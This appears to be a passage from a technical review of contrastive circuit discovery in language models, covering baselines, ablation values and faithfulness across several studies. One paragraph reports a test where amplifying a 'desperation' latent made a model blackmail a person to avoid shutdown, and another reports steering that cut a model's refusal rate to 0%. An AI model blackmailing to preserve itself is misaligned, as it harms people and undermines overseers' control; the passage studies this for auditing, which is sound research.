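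The same latent came first on both lists, and amplifying it had a stronger effect than amplifying any other latent on them. It is most active on heated political argument, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote aggressive and incendiary text, so they named it the "provocative" feature. It is surprising that a single latent can push a model towards both giving bad health advice and flattering a user's beliefs, because the two don't look much alike.

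The two lists differ in two ways. The activation list contrasts two models and records how active each latent is, while the attribution list contrasts two completions from one model and estimates each latent's effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a list ranked by attribution to the bad completion alone, so the improvement could come mostly from using attribution rather than from the subtraction. They expect the subtraction to reduce the influence of whatever the two completions share, which is plausible, but they don't test this.

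The method also doesn't find a circuit, because it ranks latents at one layer and traces no edges. It doesn't show what activates the provocative latent or how that latent changes the answer. One could trace the latent's inputs by making it the target of an attribution graph, much as Concept-Targeted Attribution does with a probe direction.

Another limitation is that the formula simplifies by using only the latent's direction and leaving out whether the SAE would activate the latent. Two latents with nearly the same direction therefore get nearly the same attribution, even if only one is active.

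### Contrastive circuits that mostly overlap

A circuit found with a contrast score can still have much in common with other circuits. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. This sentence contained a low number, a high number or, in the control prompts, a string of X's. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

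Owusu and colleagues used EAP-IG in two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find the edges that account for the change in a score between the control and the anchored prompt. The score was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the anchor, so they contrasted two answers as well as two prompts.

For each model, they compared the top 5% of edges for low anchors with the top 5% for high anchors, and found that 66% to 71% of each circuit was also in the other. To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, they kept a circuit's activations from the control prompt, replaced all others with those from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the gap in the score the circuit recovered. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and calculated the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect.

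| Edges selected using | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The same kind of anchor | 0.92–0.97 |
| The other kind of anchor | 0.93–0.98 |
| Random choice | 0.25–0.33 |

Small circuits barely affect these figures, which make the circuits look almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of the area. The measure also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides overshooting. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the top 5% of edges for high anchors recovered 107% of the gap on high-anchor prompts, while the top 5% for low anchors recovered only 46%. On low-anchor prompts, the low-anchor edges recovered 89% and the high-anchor edges 174%.

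Some of the overlap also arises because both scores include the logit of the correct answer. A part that lowers this logit whenever the prompt contains a number belongs in both circuits. To find what is specific to low anchors, we would need another contrast, such as patching between the low-anchor and high-anchor prompts and scoring one anchor's option against the other's.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models shows how little the amount of overlap reveals about function. Their circuits had 64% to 66% of their edges in common, only slightly less than the circuits for low and high anchors. Yet when the researchers tested circuits with 5% of the edges on low-anchor prompts in the base Qwen model, they found large differences:

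| Circuit found on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The base model, low anchors | 92% |
| The base model, high anchors | 99% |
| The instruction-tuned model, low anchors | 29% |

Edges, the connections between parts, mattered more than a list of parts would suggest. When Owusu and colleagues ranked whole heads and MLP layers with integrated gradients, the area under the curve was only 0.60 to 0.71, which is a reason for caution about methods that rank parts without tracing edges.

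The study doesn't include a circuit for the correct answer's logit alone, so we can't tell what the subtraction added. The score is also an imperfect measure of anchoring, since its correlation with the shift in the model's average estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 across models and anchors. The results may not carry over to questions where the model writes its own number.

### Is the contrast better than either side?

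Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, compared a contrast with each of its two sides. They wanted to select the training examples that help a model most, using three existing measures of an example's value:

- **AUM** is how far the correct answer's logit was above the best wrong answer's, averaged over training.
- **EL2N** is the size of the model's error early in training.
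- **GradAlign** is how well the example's gradient matches the gradient on a validation set.

For each measure, they took the top 15% and bottom 15% of a set of science questions and used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each group in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each circuit had 250 of the model's roughly 85,000 edges. They then scored every training example on each circuit by multiplying each edge's activation by its attribution and adding up the results. The contrastive score was the example's score on the high group's circuit minus its score on the low group's.

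Subtracting the attributions takes their sizes into account, unlike crossing out the shared edges. But the cutoff at 250 edges can distort the result. If an edge ranks 249th in one circuit and 251st in the other, the subtraction uses its full attribution in the first and treats its attribution in the second as zero.

Lee and colleagues kept the 30% of examples with the highest scores, trained the model on them and measured its accuracy:

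| Examples selected by | AUM | EL2N | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High group's circuit | 85.8% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Low group's circuit | 84.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Contrast | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Random choice | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| The measure itself | 82.3% | 85.1% | 66.2% |
| No selection (all examples) | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.4% |

The contrast did best of the three circuit scores for AUM and GradAlign but worst for EL2N, although the paper's appendix states that it did consistently better. It differed from the two separate circuits by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. Training on all the examples should give the same result in every column, but the figures vary by 0.2 points. In the paper's other experiments, which used smaller models, the standard deviation of accuracy on the same benchmark was usually below 1 point but reached about 2 points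 in one case. Chance could therefore account for much of the difference between the contrast and the separate circuits. All three circuit scores beat random selection for every measure, which is a more reliable result.

Another experiment shows that the separate circuits were not specific to their groups. Lee and colleagues retrained the model with one circuit's edges set to zero and recorded how much the AUM of each example changed:

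| Edges removed | Average change, high group | Average change, low group |
|---|---|---|
| High group's circuit | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Low group's circuit | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Random edges | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Removing the low group's circuit affected the high group as much as removing the high group's own circuit did, and far more than it affected the low group. One likely reason is that the researchers made the comparison prompts for EAP-IG by adding random noise to the whole prompt instead of changing one relevant detail. Every part of the model needed to read and answer a question can therefore show an effect. The two circuits shared between 36% and 38% of their combined edges, depending on the measure, but the edges they didn't share evidently did not give them separate functions.

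This study derived the contrast between the two groups from two finished circuits, rather than fitting a circuit to the difference. Its mixed results are therefore weak evidence about circuits selected for the difference from the start.

### Latents that look alike

Two directions can also differ in how they affect later layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the two "green" cross-layer transcoder latents mentioned at the beginning. Both are active when the prompt asks for the colour of grass, respond to similar text about green in computer code, and promote tokens related to green. Suppressing latent B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing latent A did not change it.

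To find out why, the researchers looked at which later latents each one feeds into. They calculated the strength of each connection from the vectors the two latents write and read, then weighted it by how often both are active together on real text, so that connections the model rarely uses don't dominate the list. Latent A connected to latents that write numerical colour codes, while latent B connected to latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers then asked for the numerical code for green, and this time suppressing A changed the answer to the code for blue.

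To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, suppressing one latent changed the answer to a given prompt and suppressing the others didn't. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely they were to have this effect, and measured the error as

(rank of the correct latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1).

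The error is 0 if the correct latent comes first and 1 if it comes last. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Average error |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Adding downstream connections helped more than adding the promoted tokens, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, an error of 0.457 means the correct latent ranks 2.4 on average, and an error of 0.355 means it ranks 2.1. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups and no error bars, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

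The researchers also tried this on latents related to desperation, using a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Several of the latents looked similar, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed into latents about discussing desperation. Amplifying that one latent made the model use blackmail, and amplifying the others did not. An auditor could therefore use the connections to decide which latent to monitor.

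This method compares two lists of connections without fitting a contrastive circuit, so the person or model reading the lists has to notice what differs. The method also examines what the latents cause, whereas a circuit for *D* explains why one direction scored higher than the other. Both are useful, since knowing why latent B is more active than latent A wouldn't tell us that only B affects the name of the colour.

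We could make the downstream comparison contrastive with the same algebra as before. Suppose the two latents write *d*_A and *d*_B at the same layer, and a later latent *t* reads the direction *eₜ*. With attention and normalisation frozen, the difference between their direct contributions to *t* is

(*a*_B*d*_B − *a*_A*d*_A) · *Jeₜ*,

where *a*_A and *a*_B are their activations on the prompt. If A contributes 3 to a general "green" latent and B contributes 3.2, that connection nearly cancels. If A contributes nothing to the "say green" latent and B contributes 2, that connection moves to the top of the list. This is our derivation from the formula for attribution graphs, and we know of no experiment that ranks connections this way.

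## How should the baseline be chosen?

Researchers use the word "baseline" for three things, and anyone studying a contrast score has to choose all three. Suppose we want to know why a model's state is more French than Spanish.

| Choice | Example | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Reference direction | The Spanish direction | Which score we subtract |
| Contrast prompts | Spanish translations of the French sentences | Which inputs we compare |
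| Ablation value | A part's average activation over both sets of sentences | What replaces a part when we remove it |

These choices can be made separately, but they are easy to confuse because patching makes two of them at once, with the contrast prompt also supplying the ablation value. Li and Subramani, for example, used altered prompts to score the parts of a model, then tested the resulting circuits by setting parts to zero.

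### The scale of the reference direction

The reference direction has a natural scale at the model's output, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If we halved the stored vector for "John", the difference would no longer equal that logarithm. Directions inside the model have no such scale. The length of a probe's weight vector depends partly on how the researcher trained it, and the length of a difference of averages depends on how far apart the two groups of activations are.

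The choice of baseline affects which contributions cancel. In the earlier example, where a shared part adds 8 to both scores, halving *v* leaves that part with a contribution of 8 − 4 = 4, which is again the largest, ahead of the 2 from part A. A's contribution is the same at every scale of *v* because A adds nothing to the score on *v*.

One option is to scale both directions to length 1. The contrast score is then

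*D* = |*h*| (cos(*u*, *h*) − cos(*v*, *h*)),

where |*h*| is the length of the activation. *D* is positive exactly when the activation is closer in angle to *u* than to *v*, so this version asks which direction the state points towards more. It doesn't make the scores comparable in size. Palit and colleagues scaled all their probe directions to length 1, yet in Gemma the average toxicity score was more than three times the average sentiment score, which they measured one layer earlier and on different prompts. A difference between two such scores would mostly reflect the larger one.

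Another option is to give the scores equal spread by dividing each by its standard deviation over a large set of texts. We can also subtract each score's average, which shifts *D* by a constant but doesn't change the effect of ablating any part. *D* then compares how unusually French the text is with how unusually Spanish it is. The scaling depends on the texts, so a researcher who measures the spread on news articles may get a different circuit from one who measures it on novels.

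We could also orthogonalise the directions, as Palit and colleagues did, by removing from *u* its projection onto *v*:

*u*′ = *u* − ((*u·v*)/(*v·v*)) *v*.

The score on *u*′ measures how far the activation extends along the part of *u* orthogonal to *v*. Doubling *v* doesn't change *u*′, so the scale of *v* no longer matters. But explaining this score is different from explaining why the score on *u* exceeds the score on *v*. Removing the projection corrects for overlap between the directions, but not for parts that write to both. If *u* and *v* are already orthogonal, the projection is zero, so the shared part in the example would keep all 8 of its points.

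We can compare the three options using the unit-length directions from the earlier orthogonalisation example, *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose scores on *u* have a standard deviation of 1 and scores on *v* have a standard deviation of 2.

| The part writes | Score on *u* | Score on *v* | Contribution with unit length | With equal spread | With the projection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
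| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each part cancels under one option and contributes under the other two. When the directions have unit length, a part cancels if it raises both scores by the same amount. When the scores have equal spread, it cancels if it raises them by the same number of standard deviations. When the projection is removed, it cancels if it writes exactly along *v*.

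Equal spread seems the best default for most questions of the form "why *u* rather than *v*?", because it stops the direction with the larger scores from dominating. Unit length makes more sense for two SAE latents whose directions already have length 1. The projection is useful for asking what *u* contains beyond *v*, for example whether a direction for sarcasm is more than a direction for negativity.

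Since none of these is uniquely correct, it helps to calculate the contributions with *v* at half and at double the chosen scale. A part like A, which stays near the top throughout, doesn't depend on the choice. But if a part's contribution changes from 4 at half scale to −8 at double scale, a circuit that includes it reflects the choice of scale as much as it reflects the model.

### What the contrast prompts hold fixed

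Contrast prompts should differ from the prompts of interest only in the property we want to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of contrast changes what patching finds. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

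Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested what happens when the contrast prompts are a poor match. Their method looks for pairs of SAE latents, one in each of two successive layers for which they have an SAE, that are active on the same prompt and have similar directions. Each pair gets a score:

share of target prompts where the pair is active − share of contrast prompts where it is active.

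The 30 highest-scoring pairs form the circuit. Saadatinia and colleagues then average the directions of the circuit's latents at each layer, which gives one steering vector per layer. They acknowledge that the pairs are only candidates for causal connections, because the method doesn't intervene on individual pairs.

They kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B fixed and changed the contrast prompts. For toxicity, the original contrast prompts were harmless passages from the same collection as the toxic ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the target and original contrast prompts were all multiple-choice questions. The table compares each new circuit with the original one. Edge overlap is the Jaccard index of the two sets of pairs. The last column shows how much steering lowered the probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer.

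| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Edge overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample, same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | Web pages | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample, same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
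| Sycophancy | Wikipedia articles | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | Web pages | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

For toxicity, switching the contrast prompts to unrelated web pages replaced nearly all the edges, but the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and still worked. An average of many directions doesn't show which ones went into it. The differences in how much the vectors reduced toxicity may be noise, since the reduction varied by about 0.2 from prompt to prompt, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 if the test used 50 toxic prompts. So the choice of contrast prompts for toxicity matters fairly little for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it is important for explaining the model, because the web pages produced a different circuit.

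For sycophancy, contrast prompts without the multiple-choice format made the method fail completely. An invented example shows why.

| Pair of latents | Active on sycophancy prompts | On Wikipedia articles | Score | On other multiple-choice questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer options | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.4 |

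If the baseline is Wikipedia articles, all the pairs involved in reading a multiple-choice question score highly, and they can fill all 30 places. Using other multiple-choice questions as the baseline cancels out their scores.

But a mismatch in format can't be the whole explanation. A new sample of multiple-choice questions also kept only a fifth of the edges and produced a reduction of 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues elsewhere require for a meaningful effect. When they divided all the prompts at random into new target and contrast sets, the reduction was 0.073, although the edge overlap was just 0.22. The circuit for sycophancy therefore seems unstable even with well-matched prompts. The steering vectors that failed still had a cosine of about 0.33 with the original, so a moderate cosine doesn't show that two circuits do the same thing.

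Sometimes the closest baseline is a modified version of the same prompt. To study refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Saadatinia and colleagues compared each harmful request with the same request preceded by an instruction that made the model comply. Latents that only recognise harmful content are active in both cases, so they cancel out. The researchers also read the activations at the first word of the reply, where the model commits to refusing or complying. Steering with the resulting circuit lowered the refusal rate from 89% to 0%. When they instead steered with a single difference of averages between harmful and harmless prompts, at the same nominal strength, the rate was 92%. The two methods differ in several other ways, so we can't attribute the improvement to the contrast prompts alone. Latents that respond to the added instruction can also get into the circuit, because the instruction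 appears on only one side of the comparison.

### The year 01

A contrast prompt can look harmless and still require the computation it is supposed to remove. In the best-known example, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) introduced this task. The usual contrast prompt replaces the last two digits of the starting year with 01.

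Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, pointed out that the model still has to compare years when the war starts in 1701, because it must not answer 00. Without using patching, they traced which attention heads contributed to GPT-2 small's prediction on each kind of prompt and counted how often each head appeared. All the heads that were important on the original prompts were also important on the 01 prompts. When the starting year was 00, which leaves no earlier year to rule out, the heads known to perform the comparison became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which template a person chooses.

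Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they did not repeat the patching with 00. A head can be equally active on two prompts but produce different outputs. Suppose a head promotes years after 32 on one prompt and years after 01 on the other. It appears equally often in both sets of routes, but copying its output from one prompt to the other changes the answer, so patching detects the difference.

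There is also evidence that the 01 prompts remove the information about when the war started. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gave them to the unmodified GPT-2 and scored its answers against the original starting years. On average, the years that were too early received 40 percentage points more probability than the valid ones. The 01 prompts do not remove the comparison itself. Patching with them will therefore reveal a part that carries the starting year, but the effect of a part that favours later years whatever the starting year may cancel. Such a part would be more likely to show up with 00 as the baseline.

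Other studies of the same task use other contrasts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) measures each part against its average activation over 100 sentences in which the war ends before it starts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) scores one answer against another, such as 1800 against 1840 for a war that began in 1799, and its contrast prompts shift the starting year so that the other answer becomes the natural continuation. Both answers are later than 1799, so this contrast isolates how the model finds the *next* year, not how it judges whether one year is later than another. Knowing that two circuits were found for the same task is therefore not enough to tell whether they should agree.

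Different contrasts can also give similar results. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how the protein language model ESM-3 detects repeated amino acid sequences. It compared four ways of altering the sequences, including masking and permuting amino acids. The circuits found with one method were largely contained within those found with the other three, and the paper concludes that the choice of method affects a circuit's size more than its mechanism.

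To judge whether a change of contrast matters, we need to know how much circuits vary when nothing important changes. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), edge attribution patching gave different circuits for the Mary and John task when only the names changed. In the toxicity experiment, by contrast, the circuit overlap was 82% with a new sample from the same source and 7% with web pages, so the kind of text clearly mattered.

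### What replaces a removed part

Suppose a unit adds its activation to *D* with a weight of 1. Its activation is always 6 on French sentences and 2 on Spanish ones, and our dataset contains equal numbers of both. The unit's effect on a French sentence depends on what we replace its activation with.

| Ablation value | Activation after ablation | Effect of the unit on *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
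| Average over both languages | 4 | 2 |
| Value on the Spanish translation | 2 | 4 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The unit contributes 6 in total, and 4 of that distinguishes French from Spanish. Using the average as the baseline gives 2 because the average is halfway between the French and Spanish values. This result also depends on the mixture of prompts. If 90% of the sentences were French, the average would be 5.6 and the effect only 0.4, even though the model had not changed.

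The value from the other group is the most natural baseline for explaining what separates two groups of inputs. For example, a second unit that is always at 5 has an effect of 5 compared with zero, but no effect compared with either of the other values. This unit belongs in the circuit if we want to know what the model needs to produce *D* at all, but not if we want to know what makes French sentences different.

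Another disadvantage of zero is that the unit may never be zero on real text. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(3 − *a*), where *a* is the unit's activation. The neuron outputs 0 on French sentences and 1 on Spanish ones, but setting *a* to zero raises its output to 3, higher than on any sentence in the dataset. Part of the measured effect then comes from a state that the model never reaches by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda call the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the average here is also artificial, since it is 4 and no sentence gives the unit that activation.

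### Noise and token replacement

Early patching studies often added random noise to the model's representation of the important words instead of writing contrast prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with replacing the words with related ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". In both cases, they then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought back the right answer.

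The two methods gave different results for the same model. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, MLP layers around layer 16 appeared especially important under noise. The peak there was two to five times higher than under token replacement, where it hardly stood out. On the Mary and John task, the methods also identified different attention heads. One head, already known to help by detecting the repeated name, seemed to *harm* performance under noise. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism Zhang and Nanda were trying to observe.

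They recommended token replacement because it keeps the inputs realistic, although they didn't claim that results from noise were false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the amount of noise is critical, because with slightly less than the original studies used, the model can still recover the correct answer. Few researchers have used noise in recent years.

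### When the replacement leaves the behaviour in place

Realistic replacements have the opposite risk, because they may not remove the behaviour. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that takes a set of data points and writes a formula to fit them. They looked for the parts that make it write a particular operator, such as the sine or the logarithm. Before searching for circuits, they replaced every candidate part at once and checked whether the operator was still among the model's three most likely choices. They compared three replacements:

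- the average activation over 1,000 equations;
- the average over altered versions of the same equation, with the operator exchanged for various unrelated ones (resampling);
- the activation on one altered version, with the operator exchanged for its closest relative, such as sine for cosine.

| Replacement | Sine still in the top three | Logarithm still in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 12% |
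| Resampling | 24% | 54% |
| Closest relative | 70% | 33% |

Sine was always in the top three when nothing was replaced, and 24% of the time under resampling. Van Breda and Acar cite the 24% as a failure to remove the behaviour, but in their results the failure was even larger for the logarithm. They recommend using the average as the baseline. The circuits it gave also tended to be smaller and passed their tests more often.

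The top three is a generous criterion, however, because the model chooses from only about 20 symbols. Under resampling, sine was the *first* choice just 3% of the time and the logarithm never was, so resampling did remove most of the behaviour. The 70% for the closest relative is also to be expected, because an equation with a cosine still needs a trigonometric function, which makes sine a good second choice. This baseline is therefore suitable for explaining why the model wrote a sine rather than a cosine, but not for explaining everything that leads to a sine. The score for that comparison would be the logit of sine minus the logit of cosine, because a score should ignore whatever the baseline holds fixed, which here includes the need for a trigonometric function.

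This check is useful for any contrast score because faithfulness depends on its result, *m*(∅), the score with everything ablated. In the earlier example, the full model scored 4, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1, so faithfulness was 0.8. If ablating everything gives 3 instead, because the replacement hardly removes the behaviour, faithfulness is 0.4/1 = 0.4. If it gives −4, as it might when the contrast prompts favour *v* as strongly as the originals favour *u*, faithfulness is 7.4/8 ≈ 0.93. In practice the circuit's score would change too, but faithfulness figures are still hard to compare when *m*(∅) differs.

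Small circuits are especially sensitive to the choice of ablation value because nearly all of the model is set to it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and tests each circuit by replacing all other connections with their values on a contrast prompt. With average values instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0, while a third still reached 0.92. The circuits that still worked after a change of ablation value generally contained most of the model. The small circuits still explain the behaviour, but only relative to the contrast prompts.

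A broad claim about many circuits can hold across baselines even when changing the baseline would alter any one of the circuits. Li and Subramani, for example, repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and still found that circuits of heads and MLP layers were not specific to a task.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting

Based on these cases, we recommend the following order of work, though we know of no study that has tested it as a whole.

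1. State the question in full, for example "Why is the state more French than Spanish on these sentences, compared with their Spanish translations?" This fixes the reference direction and the contrast prompts together.
2. Choose the scale of the two directions before looking at any circuit. Report the spread of both scores and which parts stay in the circuit when *v* is halved or doubled.
3. Measure both scores on the contrast prompts. If the score on *u* barely falls, the prompts haven't removed the property. If unrelated scores change as well, such as one for the length or format of the text, the prompts differ in too much.
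4. Find the circuit again with a new sample of the same kind of contrast prompts. The overlap between the two circuits shows how much variation to expect by chance.
5. Choose the ablation value to suit the question. Values from the contrast prompts explain what separates the two groups, averages explain what varies within the dataset, and zeros include whatever is always present.
6. Ablate everything and report the resulting *D*, along with the score on each direction.
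7. Test the finished circuit with a second ablation value and report both results, even if one is much worse.

Step 4 should come before any claim that a different kind of contrast changes the circuit. Comparisons between circuits should also use the same ablation value throughout, as *Circuit Condensation* does.

The best contrast prompts for finding a circuit may not be the best for checking it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because they narrow down what each part tracks. For confirmation, they recommend a wide range of changes that together vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. A French circuit found by comparing translations should therefore also be tested on sentences about new topics and in other languages. Measuring how the results vary across prompt templates is part of testing the circuit rather than choosing the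 baseline.

### Working without contrast prompts

Sometimes there is no good contrast prompt. If a model switches from English to French halfway through a real conversation, we may be unable to write a second conversation that is the same except for the switch. Writing matched pairs also takes time and restricts the study to sentences that fit a template.

Ferrando and Voita's method works on any single text. It starts from the model's final vector for a token and asks which of the vectors that make up this sum are closest to it. If the sum is *y* and one of its terms is *z*, the closeness of *z* is

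max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z* − *y*‖, 0),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total closeness of all the terms gives each one's importance. The method keeps the terms above a threshold, then repeats the process for the vectors that produced them, layer by layer.

For example, suppose *y* = (4, 2) is the sum of three vectors.

| Vector | ‖*z* − *y*‖ | Closeness | Importance |
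|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 5 | 71% |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 29% |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The whole procedure needs one run of the model. On 50 examples of the Mary and John task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

The routes Ferrando and Voita traced contained the heads that patching had already found, along with several general-purpose heads that appeared on almost every prompt. Subtracting how often each head appeared on contrast prompts removed the general-purpose heads. So a researcher can trace the routes first and add a contrast later, or try several contrasts without retracing them.

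For a contrast score, the method has two weaknesses. It gives zero importance to a vector that opposes the total, as in the last row of the table, so it could miss a part that puts *u* ahead by lowering the score on *v*. It also explains the whole vector *y* rather than the difference between its scores on *u* and *v*. An attribution graph rooted at *u* − *v* avoids both problems because it keeps the signs and measures only contributions to *D*, and it needs only one prompt.

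But both methods still have a baseline. The direct contribution of a part, (*u* − *v*)·*cᵢ*, is how much *D* would fall if we set that part's output to zero and held everything after it fixed. The baseline is therefore zero, even though no one chose it. In the French example, one unit would get 6 and the unit that is always at 5 would get 5. The film-review latent stayed in the sentiment graphs for the same reason.

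A sensible compromise is to trace single prompts first, then write contrast prompts to test the parts that stand out. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models process different languages, took a similar approach by combining information flow routes with patching. The routes needed no matched pairs but tended to give larger circuits with more general-purpose parts, while patching gave more detail. The two methods agreed on the paper's main claims except where it notes otherwise.

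## How can a contrastive circuit be tested?

A contrastive circuit has to reproduce the difference between two scores, so the first test is faithfulness, with *D* as the score:

faithfulness = (*D*(*C*) − *D*(∅)) / (*D*(*M*) − *D*(∅)).

As before, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 is perfect, and values can fall below 0 or above 1.

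A circuit can be faithful to both scores and still fail this test. Suppose the full model scores 10 on *u* and 9 on *v*, and ablating everything brings both scores to 0, so *D*(∅) is 0 too.

| | Score on *u* | Score on *v* | *D* | Faithfulness for *u* | For *v* | For *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First circuit | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second circuit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1 |

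The first circuit reproduces at least 95% of each score but only half of the contrast, because the half point it misses on *u* is 5% of that score but half of the contrast. The second circuit, which consists of parts A and B from the earlier example, reproduces the whole contrast but little of either score. It explains why the score on *u* is higher than the score on *v*, but not why the score on *u* is 10. A researcher should report how much of both scores and of *D* a circuit reproduces, because the figure for *D* alone doesn't show which kind of circuit it is.

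### When the difference is close to zero

Faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, so it can be unreliable when that effect is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give an extreme example in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit for each pair of prompts in a subject–verb agreement task and measured how far its faithfulness was from 1. The distance was small for most pairs that used the same sentence template, but about 20 for one pair. For that pair, the distance was only 0.27 when the circuit had 31 edges, but around 80 at some larger sizes.

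The worst values usually came from pairs where the full model's effect was close to zero. Without the division, the error tended to be larger for pairs with large effects. Wu and colleagues conclude that an extreme value mostly reflects the division rather than a bad circuit. This matters for contrastive circuits because *D* is small whenever the two scores are similar.

Here is an invented example with two prompts and an ablated *D* of 0.

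| | Full model's *D* | Circuit's *D* | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Both added up | 4.02 | 4.02 | 1 |

The two faithfulness values average about 6, which makes the circuit look very unfaithful. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives 1. But this makes the circuit look perfect only because its errors cancel: it is 0.2 too low on one prompt and 0.2 too high on the other. The mean squared error in *D*, 0.04 here, avoids both problems and is worth reporting alongside the ratio.

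### Removing the circuit

If the circuit produces the contrast, removing it from an otherwise intact model should sharply reduce *D*. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 75 circuits for copying tokens. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

Breaking the whole model would also bring *D* to zero, so a collapse of *D* isn't enough evidence by itself. We can check for this with the common level, the average of the scores on *u* and *v*.

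| Parts removed | Score on *u* | Score on *v* | *D* | Common level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 |
| A and B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A, B and the shared part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A and B eliminates the contrast and leaves most of the common level, as expected if these parts are specific to the difference. Removing all three eliminates both the contrast and the common level. But a fall in the common level doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong. A gate that both scores depend on can belong in the circuit, even though closing it lowers both scores. We know of no study that reports the common level for two internal directions.

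The result of running a circuit by itself also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that their circuits had in common across all kinds of input, keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A test of a circuit made of edges should therefore keep only those edges.

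### Random controls and new prompts

A circuit should do better than an equally large random set of parts. Each circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This is a weak test, though, because they drew the random edges from the whole model, most of which probably have little to do with copying. A stricter test would compare the circuit with random parts that come from the same layers and have similar activations, and would also use those parts in the removal test.

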